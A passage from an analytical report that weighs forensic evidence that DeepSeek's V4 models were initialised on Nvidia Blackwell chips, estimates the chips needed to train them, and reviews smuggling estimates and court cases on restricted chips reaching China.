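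DePue matched six models to Blackwell, and the strongest evidence for each ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The weakest single test in the study reached 20 sigma. Even in 6 trillion attempts, the chance of getting a 20-sigma result by luck is less than 1 in 10^75.

These figures rule out chance, but the match could be just as strong, and the conclusion still wrong, if DePue had misunderstood how PyTorch arranges the numbers or if some other chip produced the same arrangement. The checks on real chips and on models with known hardware therefore matter more than the difference between 49 and 1,385 sigma.

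A failed search would also mean little, because 6 trillion combinations can cover only a tiny part of the about 18 quintillion seeds that PyTorch accepts. The method works best when a developer has chosen a short, ordinary seed and some of the starting values have survived. It can produce strong evidence that a certain type of chip filled a table, but it cannot show that a developer never used that type.

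### The results for DeepSeek

| Model | Released | SMs | Matching Nvidia chips | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 132 | H100, H200, H800 | DeepSeek had named the H800 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200, B300 | reproduced on a real B300; AMD excluded |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200, GB300 | not reproduced on a real chip; AMD not excluded |

The result for V3 agrees with DeepSeek's own account of its hardware. But H100s would have produced the same result, so it does not settle the older dispute over whether DeepSeek had chips that Nvidia could not legally sell in China.

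The method also does not show when DeepSeek first used Blackwells. R1, which started from V3's weights, would carry V3's Hopper pattern even if all its later training had taken place on newer chips. DeepSeek could have started using Blackwells at any point in the sixteen months between the releases of V3 and V4.

If both results are right, DeepSeek must have had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system, because V4-Flash and V4-Pro match different products. The US official described only one location, a data centre probably in Inner Mongolia. Both kinds could have been there, but DeepSeek could also have used one cluster in China and another abroad. The match for V4-Pro also fits poorly with reports that the smugglers preferred eight-GPU servers.

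The match for V4-Flash suggests that Huawei's chips, which were reportedly used to train that model, were brought in at a later stage. It also contradicts the news reports that DeepSeek had trained V4 without Nvidia chips.

### Reproducing the starting weights on real chips

For V4-Flash, DePue went beyond the statistical match by running ordinary PyTorch on a B300 with the recovered seed. Antipov (2026) reports the results in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of starting weights with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of these rows matched bit for bit. An H100 did not reproduce the rows.

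The exact match of 445 rows is the best single piece of evidence in the study. Each row contains thousands of numbers, so not even one could match bit for bit by accident. The rows must have come from that seed and that arrangement, and training must have left them unchanged. Another 16 rows matched closely but not exactly, as they would if training had changed them slightly. The remaining eight may have changed more.

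An H100 did not produce the same rows from the same seed, so not every recent Nvidia chip would have done so. But the success on a B300 does not mean that DeepSeek used a B300, since a B200 would arrange the numbers in the same way.

Of the other five models, DePue confirmed only Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a real chip. Antipov reports that a GB200 reproduced all 13 of Kimi K3's surviving rows. This slightly strengthens the case for V4-Pro, because it shows that a real GB200 arranges its numbers as the method assumes, but the match for V4-Pro itself is still based on statistics.

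### The AMD alternative

A chip from another maker could produce the same arrangement if it used the same number of threads. Unemployment Labs identified one candidate, AMD's MI300X, which also needs a US licence for export to China. An operator can configure the MI300X to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then fills tables in the same order as the corresponding Blackwell chips.

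DePue looked for tiny differences in the weights that could show whether an AMD or Nvidia chip had produced them. The two makers' chips give slightly different results for one of the calculations. According to Owen, V4-Flash had 377 values for which these results would differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had altered them. If an AMD chip had produced the weights, many of these values should have matched AMD's result.

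The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, including V4-Pro. Unemployment Labs considers it very unlikely that AMD chips were used for them, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. There are other reasons to doubt that AMD chips were used for V4-Pro. DeepSeek's published code is for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and its technical report mentions testing on Nvidia and Huawei chips but not on AMD's. When V4 came out, AMD's engineers needed about a month to make it run well on their hardware, which would probably have been easier if DeepSeek had already developed the model on it.

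If DeepSeek had used AMD chips for V4-Pro, the official would have been wrong about the maker, but the export question would be much the same because AMD's MI300X is also restricted.

### Models with known hardware

DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had said publicly which hardware they used, and the result matched the developer's statement every time. A method that was wrong one time in eight would have only about a 4% chance of getting all 24 right.

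The value of this test for identifying Blackwell depends on which chips the 24 models were trained on, because a method that always returned "Hopper" could pass a test of only Hopper models. One relevant model is Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia says it trained partly on Blackwell GB200s. Unemployment Labs found 152 SMs for it, the correct number for a GB200 and the same as for V4-Pro.

The results for other Chinese developers are a further check. Three of them changed from Hopper to Blackwell within a few months of DeepSeek:

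| Laboratory | Latest release matched to Hopper before the change | First release matched to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 |

The other results make it unlikely that a new version of PyTorch, rather than new chips, changed the order of the numbers. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper, as does Ant Group's model from August. The method found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which its developer, Meituan, says it trained on specialised AI chips.

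The Kimi K3 result also has outside support. During the summer, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", as Tom's Hardware reported. DePue's method later matched Moonshot's model to a GB200 or GB300, which is consistent with Kratsios's claim. This agreement makes it somewhat more believable that US officials had good information about Chinese developers' hardware, including DeepSeek's.

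### From the starting weights to the training run

The fingerprint shows which type of chip generated the model's initial random weights, before training began. Strictly, this proves only minimal use of Blackwell. At two bytes per weight, V4-Flash needs 568 GB of memory, so it would fit on a single server with eight B200s. V4-Pro needs 3.2 terabytes, about a quarter of the memory in a GB200 rack. Filling that much memory with random numbers takes seconds, while pretraining takes weeks or months on thousands of chips.

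It would be odd, though, for DeepSeek to have used Blackwells only to generate the initial random weights. A training program normally does this as its first step, on the same chips that then do the training. H800s could have produced equally good random numbers in seconds, so if DeepSeek had wanted to train V4 on them, it would have had no practical reason to generate the numbers on Blackwells and then copy terabytes of them to another cluster.

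A small trial on Blackwells would not explain the match either. If engineers had tested V4's design on a few rented B200s before starting the real run on Hopper chips, the real run would have begun with new starting weights. Those weights would have had the Hopper arrangement even if the engineers had used the same seed. The published weights would contain a Blackwell pattern only if the engineers had carried over the weights from the trial.

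The 24 known cases support the same inference. The method detects only the chip that produced the starting weights, yet its result matched the hardware the developer had disclosed in every case. Developers therefore usually produce the starting weights on the same kind of chip they use for training. But these developers were willing to disclose their hardware, and a company with several scattered clusters, some of which it wanted to keep secret, might work differently.

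Moving a model to different chips later in its training is more plausible. By then the weights contain the results of expensive work, and engineers have good reason to copy them to whatever chips are available. DePue found an example at Moonshot. Kimi K2.7-Code, which came out six weeks before K3, uses weights from the company's Hopper period but contains a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot apparently used Blackwells to add a new component to a model it had started on older chips.

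The evidence is therefore strongest for the beginning of V4's pretraining and weaker for each stage after that. DeepSeek could have finished the pretraining on other chips, or used other chips for reinforcement learning. Either would be compatible with the official's claim that DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells, unless the official meant that it used them for all of the training. The study also estimates how many Blackwells each model needed, but this assumes that the same chips filled the weights and did the training.

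### Where the chips were and who owned them

Unemployment Labs says its findings do not establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls. A B200 bought from a smuggler would leave the same values in V4-Flash as a rented one.

DeepSeek could have rented Blackwell chips abroad. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes Chinese companies using data centres in other countries, often in Southeast Asia. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, said Nvidia chips could be in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". If DeepSeek did this, the match with Blackwell could be correct even if the official's claim about Inner Mongolia was wrong.

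If the study is right, the chips that DeepSeek was known to have in China cannot alone explain the patterns in V4. An H800 has 132 SMs and an H20 has 78, so neither would produce them. Huawei's chips have a different design and do not run Nvidia's software. The study therefore implies that DeepSeek had some access to Blackwells, either in a foreign data centre or through a supply that US rules did not allow.

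### Reception

News outlets mostly accepted the findings, but several claimed more than the evidence showed. Bruno Ferreira wrote in the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* that the study was "strong evidence" that the developers had used Blackwells for training. Owen points out that the technology site TechCrunch also wrote of training, while the study, he says, goes only as far as initialization.

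That contrast slightly overstates the study's caution. Its summary says that the fingerprint supports the inference about training "without proving" it. But one of the main findings describes the six models as "Blackwell-trained" in its heading, and another says that Chinese laboratories have started "training on Blackwell". A journalist who read only the headings would have thought the study had established that the models were trained on Blackwell chips.

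DePue once worked for OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek and has accused it of distillation. This matters less than it would for an anonymous source, because others can check the central result. DePue put the code for the checks and samples of the weights on GitHub. Finding the seed was the most demanding step, but now that it is known, another researcher can test the V4-Flash result by running PyTorch on a B200 or B300 and comparing the output with DeepSeek's published weights.

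Antipov wrote on 16 November, four days after the study came out, that nobody had yet independently confirmed all of its conclusions. In early December there was still no sign of a full replication or a detailed technical criticism. The most useful replication would be of the result for V4-Pro, DeepSeek's flagship. Reproducing some of its rows on a real GB200 would make that result nearly as well supported as the one for V4-Flash. A successful test for AMD's characteristic values would remove most of the remaining doubt about which company made the chips.

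Deccan Herald reported that the official had expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of US chips. But few people outside a small group of specialists would have known that the order of the starting weights could identify a chip.

Neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia appears to have responded to the study. DeepSeek could easily respond by naming the chips on which it started training V4 and, if it rented them legally abroad, saying so.

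## How many chips the training would have needed

DeepSeek did not disclose how many chips it used to train V4, but outsiders can estimate the number from its technical report, which states how many weights the model uses for each token and how many tokens of text DeepSeek pretrained it on.

### The formula

Engineers call the weights that a model uses for a token its active parameters. The standard approximation for the computing work of pretraining is:

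training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters not used for a token are left out of the count.

Two divisions turn this total into a number of chips:

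GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

number of chips = GPU-hours ÷ length of the run in hours

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed used for the model's calculations. It is always well below 100%, mainly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

### A check on V3

V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The H800 has the same computing power as the H100, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* notes, so its peak on 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion operations a second. At 35% utilization it would perform 346 trillion, and pretraining would take 2.64 million GPU-hours.

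DeepSeek reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours and post-training took 5,000, for the total of 2.788 million that DeepSeek advertised.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because 35% is almost exactly the utilization that DeepSeek's own figures imply. DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), allows a slightly better check. It reports that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found no sign that the company had understated the cost and that, if anything, the GPU-hours seemed high for a model of this design.

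Utilization figures for V3's training run range from 23% to 44%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives 39% or 44%, depending on how one counts the work of attention. The simple formula leaves that work out and yields 35%. Epoch AI calculated 23% because it measured the chips against their higher peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the training. A utilization figure is therefore useful only together with the peak it refers to. Applying 35% to the H800's 8-bit peak, for example, would predict half the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported.

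### V4-Pro and V4-Flash

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. That is a quarter fewer than V3, even though DeepSeek used more than twice as much text.

The table uses the chip types that Unemployment Labs matched to the two V4 models, with 35% utilization of the 16-bit peak throughout.

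| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip | H800 | B200 | GB200 |
| Working speed (trillion operations a second) | 346 | 788 | 875 |
| GPU-hours | 2.64 million | 0.88 million | 3.08 million |
| Chips for a 60-day run | 1,830 | 610 | 2,140 |

Training V4-Pro on 2,140 GPUs would take 30 GB200 racks and about 3.6 megawatts of power. That is a small installation for the AI industry, and it would not need a specially built site on the scale of the big US data centres.

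The estimate varies a good deal with the assumptions. The next table shows how many GB200s V4-Pro would have needed at different working speeds and run lengths.

| Working speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (20% of the 16-bit peak) | 7,490 | 3,740 | 2,500 |
| 875 (35% of the 16-bit peak) | 4,280 | 2,140 | 1,430 |
| 1,048 (measured on a model of V3's design) | 3,570 | 1,790 | 1,190 |
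| 1,750 (35% of the 8-bit peak) | 2,140 | 1,070 | 710 |

The measured speed comes from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which tested Nvidia's training software on several generations of chips. An H100 reached 368 trillion operations a second, a GB200 1,048 trillion and a GB300 1,233 trillion. The H100 result is close to what DeepSeek achieved on its H800s. Based on the other two results, 35% seems a slightly cautious assumption for Blackwell. However, these tests were carefully tuned, and DeepSeek writes much of its own software, so its speeds may differ.

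V4 also has a more complicated design than V3, so V3's utilization may not apply to it. When the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained V4-Pro further on Huawei chips, sparse attention took about a quarter of the calculation time, according to *SLAI T-Rex*. For most of that time, the arithmetic circuits sat idle while the chips fetched scattered pieces of data. Nvidia's chips may lose less time this way, but the lowest speed in the table is still plausible.

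The highest speed would require 70% of the 16-bit peak, well above anything in the Megatron tests. DeepSeek's use of 4-bit weights would not have helped, because *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing hardware multiplies 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers.

The number of chips needed depends as much on the length of the run as on the speed, and DeepSeek has not disclosed the length. V3's pretraining took less than two months, but a company short of chips could have trained V4-Pro for four months.

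### Comparison with the reported numbers

Unemployment Labs used the same formula, also with 35% utilization, and assumed that training took two to three months for V4-Pro and six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

| Model | Best estimate (Blackwell GPUs) | Full range | Formula alone, same run lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 1,430–2,140 |
| V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 650–870 |

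Its best estimates are somewhat higher than the formula alone gives, perhaps because they allow for interruptions or later stages of training. Its estimate for V3, 2,000 to 2,500 chips, is also higher than the formula gives, and happens to include the actual number, 2,048. These differences are small compared with the width of the ranges.

The estimates agree with The Information's "several thousand" Blackwells, and the one for V4-Pro nearly matches PhoneArena's figure of 2,000 to 2,300, which can't be traced to a source. This does little to confirm either figure, because the estimated ranges are so wide. The top of the range is eight times the bottom for V4-Pro and eighteen times for V4-Flash. Training V4-Pro would have taken seven years with 50 Blackwells and less than three days with 50,000, so the calculation could have exposed a figure that was far too low or far too high. But almost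 any figure from 1,000 to 6,000 would have been consistent with it.

The close match with PhoneArena's figure also involves the wrong chips. PhoneArena wrote of B100s and B200s, but V4-Flash is the model whose weights match the B200, and the best estimate for it is only 1,000 to 1,500 chips. Someone inventing a number for DeepSeek's cluster could also easily have started from the 2,048 chips the company disclosed for V3.

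DeepSeek could have trained both V4 models on only part of its stock of chips. If it trained them at the same time, the best estimates add up to between 3,000 and 4,000 chips.

### The same job on H800s or Huawei chips

DeepSeek could lawfully have bought H800s in China until the US tightened its rules in November 2023, and H20s for much of the period. US controls do not stop it from buying Huawei's chips in China. The table shows how many of each chip V4-Pro's pretraining would have needed.

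| Chip | Working speed (trillion operations a second) | Chip-hours | Chips for 60 days | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 875 | 3.1 million | 2,140 | 1,430 |
| H800 | 346 | 7.8 million | 5,410 | 3,600 |
| Ascend 910C, tuned software | 270 | 10.0 million | 6,920 | 4,620 |
| Ascend 910C, public software | 92 | 29.2 million | 20,300 | 13,500 |
| H20 | 52 | 52.0 million | 36,100 | 24,100 |

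The H20 was a poor choice for this job, but the H800 was a reasonable one. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 could have pretrained V4-Pro in 158 days and V4-Flash in another 41. The total, about six and a half months, fits within the sixteen months between the releases of V3 and V4.

SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s. If all of them had worked together, they could have pretrained V4-Pro in about a month. But SemiAnalysis added that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, kept them in more than one place and also needed them for research, trading and serving users. The largest cluster DeepSeek has described is the one for V3. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, its network had room for 16,384 GPUs, but the company installed only a little over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

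The table's two speeds for Huawei's 910C are the chip's estimated peak of 790 trillion operations a second multiplied by the utilization that the Shenzhen team measured before and after tuning its software. That tuning came too late for V4, so DeepSeek would have had to do similar work on its own, and for a much longer run. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that the 910C also has no built-in support for the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains its models.

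Cunningham's own estimate is less favourable to Huawei than the table, where one GB200 equals about three tuned 910Cs. He estimates that matching one GB300 in training would take eight to ten 910Cs, once breakdowns and communication delays are included. At that ratio, a 60-day run would need roughly 17,000 to 21,000 of Huawei's chips.

China had that many Huawei chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. McGuire cites a much lower forecast from the US Commerce Department, but even that was 200,000. It is less clear whether DeepSeek had enough of them. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. By Cunningham's ratio for training, they would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s,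 which is still enough to pretrain V4-Pro in under three months. But Liang was speaking after V4's release and mentioned the newer Ascend 950 series, so the allocation is poor evidence of what DeepSeek had in 2025. Cunningham thinks the chips could handle most of DeepSeek's inference and post-training, but finds nothing in the transcript to establish that V4 was pretrained on them.

Another Chinese company, Meituan, has shown that such a run is possible. Its *LongCat-2.0* has 1.6 trillion weights, about 48 billion of them active, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than for V4-Pro. Meituan used 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan did not name the chips, but Cunningham infers from their limited memory that they were probably similar to Huawei's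 older 910B, and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. The account comes from Meituan itself, but the numbers are consistent, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia pattern in the model's weights.

DeepSeek could therefore have trained V4 on hardware it was allowed to own. This weakens a popular argument for the US allegation, that the model is too good or too large for DeepSeek to have trained without banned chips, but not the forensic evidence about which chips DeepSeek used to start the training.

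### Experiments and failed runs

All these figures cover only one successful pretraining run per model. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, they leave out earlier experiments. Developers first try many designs on smaller models, and some large runs fail. Cunningham suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model.

Post-training has grown as well. It took less than 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours, but Epoch AI estimated that the first round of reinforcement learning for R1 took 6.1 × 10²³ operations, nearly a fifth as many as V3's pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined their abilities in a single model. DeepSeek did not publish how much computing this took.

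If the two final runs were a fifth of the total, the whole V4 project would have taken about 49 million H800-hours. To finish in the sixteen months after V3, DeepSeek would have needed about 4,200 H800s running continuously. That is twice the size of V3's cluster but less than half of the H800s that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had. About 1,700 Blackwells could have done the same work. DeepSeek also had other models to train and a fast-growing number of users to serve during those months, so it had good reason to want the faster chips. But by this arithmetic H800s could also have done the training, because it takes the same number of operations on either chip.

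## Estimates and court cases on chips reaching China

A few thousand Blackwells would have been enough to train V4. Outsiders don't need to know anything about DeepSeek to investigate whether a Chinese company could get that many in 2025. Court cases, press investigations, trade statistics and an estimate that combines several such sources suggest that a company could easily have got access to them, both inside China and in data centres abroad.

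### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling. It covers chips of all generations that smugglers physically moved into China through 2025. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI started from 12 alleged cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. A US prosecution over servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer (141,000 H100-equivalents) and allegations about the Singapore company Megaspeed (111,000) account for almost 90% of that computing power. Epoch AI assumes that half of the Super Micro chips and 80% of the Megaspeed chips were B200s, or about 80,000 B200s in total. The other ten cases involve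 older chips.

The Megaspeed figure is the weaker of the two. The company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites, so 50,000 seemed to be missing. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers, and Nvidia says it investigated the claim and "debunked" it, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In its model, Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 having reached China, but assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers did.

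To adjust for undiscovered smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that the known cases are about 25% of the total, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). There is no direct evidence for this number, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%. It chose these over the lower rates for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can often trace that person's earlier deals through records.

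A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Taking the midpoints for Super Micro and Megaspeed reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, which leaves about 150,000. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
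| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI simulated the full version of the calculation by running it many times with random values for each uncertain number. The median result was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A second estimate is based on the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for companies that import chips without a dealer. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an even wider range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

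The published figure averages the results of the two simulations, with more weight on the one based on alleged cases. Averaging produces a narrower range than either simulation alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. The errors partly overlap because some of the same dealers and deals appear in both simulations, so the bottom of the published range, 290,000, looks a little too high. Epoch AI also says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, but that figure assumes the allegations are true, and the results of its own simulation of alleged cases include totals as low as 180,000.

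Earlier estimates by the Washington think tank CNAS for 2024 and the newsletter ChinaTalk for 2025 add up to about 452,000 H100-equivalents. This total is well within Epoch AI's range but gives it only limited support, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS.

These doubts matter much more for estimates of China's total stock than for whether DeepSeek could have obtained 3,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 280,000 smuggled chips, about half of them Blackwells. DeepSeek would have needed about 2% of those 140,000 Blackwells. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, 110,000 chips, the same split would mean about 55,000 Blackwells.

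### Prosecutions

The court cases provide firmer evidence than the estimate, though most of the charges are still unproven. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest case. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the final user, and that a logistics firm then repacked some servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

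Fortune (2026) reported that the servers contained H200s and B200s. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about 16,000 GPUs at roughly $31,000 per chip, the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures. If half of them were B200s, this one scheme delivered about 8,000 Blackwells in a few weeks, more than Unemployment Labs' highest estimate for training V4-Pro.

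Prosecutors also allege that the group set out thousands of non-working copies of the servers for inspectors to count, after the real ones had already left for China. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly loosened serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the copies. These allegations make The Information's account of staged data centres, which Nvidia had called "far-fetched", harder to dismiss, although the smugglers in that account showed inspectors real servers.

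Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). The plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed but does not establish that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, had pleaded not guilty. His trial is due in 2027, and an inquiry led by Super Micro's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026).

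In a smaller case, Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to fund the scheme. Prosecutors valued it at $160 million or more, including attempted exports. That sum would buy about 6,000 H100s at $25,000 each, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China, based on the plea deal. The case shows that a fairly small group could get more than a thousand Nvidia chips into China, but the network dealt in H100s and H200s, which could not have left the Blackwell patterns in V4's weights.

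In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China (PBS News' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026)). The scheme involved 130 servers with B300s, which are Blackwell chips, and prosecutors described an Nvidia manager as its "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight GPUs per server, the servers would hold 1,040 chips, about the number Unemployment Labs thinks DeepSeek needed for V4-Flash, whose weights match a B200 or B300. Many other buyers would have wanted a cluster of that size, so the similarity is no reason to think these servers went to DeepSeek.

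US prosecutors have brought other cases, including one accusing a California company owner of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*) and another alleging a plan to ship chips through Thailand (US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). The number of cases is growing, but this may reflect Washington's greater effort to find smuggling rather than an increase in smuggling itself. Prosecutors also mostly charge people they can arrest, which leaves out most buyers in China.

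### Blackwells on open sale

A Financial Times investigation in July 2025 found dealers advertising B200 servers to buyers in China on social media, and put sales of restricted Nvidia chips at more than $1 billion in three months. Lee and Li report in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* that one distributor, Gate of the Era, sold several hundred servers for almost $400 million. At the advertised prices, that would be 800 to 950 servers with eight B200s each, or about 6,500 to 7,600 GPUs. A single dealer could therefore have supplied all the Blackwells that DeepSeek is said to have had, and done so before V4's training likely began.

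Dealers could advertise because the trade breaks US law but not Chinese law. Lee and Li write that Chinese rules allow imports of the chips if the importer clears customs and pays the taxes, and Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China is also legal. For a company like DeepSeek, the main risks were poor support and pressure from Beijing to buy domestic chips.

Dealers may advertise chips they don't have or exaggerate their sales, but the newspaper also relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia took part in or knew of the sales, PC Gamer reported. Nvidia told the newspaper there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Jensen Huang abandoned that position before the Senate in December 2026.

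The Financial Times figure and the Super Micro case may well include some of the same servers, so adding them together could count those servers twice. The newspaper named Super Micro as a maker of servers popular on the black market, and the three months its figure covers include the weeks in which prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China.

Epoch AI recounts that in August 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted Nvidia chips, and that one dealer described a single order for 2,000. Those chips predated Blackwell, but a dealer who already had customers and a route into China could switch to Blackwells when they came out.

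Government records show a much smaller trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million, between 2023 and 2025. These numbers are far lower than Epoch AI's because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. It searched for buyers in Chinese government records, where a private company such as DeepSeek would be unlikely to appear.

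### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

On 4 December 2026 SemiAnalysis said its data showed that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. At about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU in a B200 server, that would run about 840,000 B200s, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range. If many of the chips were Hoppers, which do less computing per watt, the H100-equivalent total would be lower. SemiAnalysis could also count almost another year of smuggling, since Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025.

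Part of the firm's evidence is public. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Most of the difference has an innocent explanation. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are sent. A Taiwanese server sent to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's statistics and as an import from Taiwan in China's.

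The gap shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which don't need a licence, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. Servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server and close to what Chinese dealers charged for eight B200s in 2025. Nanos and colleagues estimate that these shipments are worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

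The price argument is good evidence that many of the machines were AI servers, but an average price cannot show which chips they contained. It is less useful for V4, because most of the $11 billion worth of servers probably arrived too late for its training. The average price jumped in 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 that April.

Outsiders cannot easily check the 1.5-gigawatt figure because SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data to subscribers. A dramatic number is also good advertising for the firm, but its customers include investors and chip companies that lose money if its data are wrong, so it has some reason to be careful.

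### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

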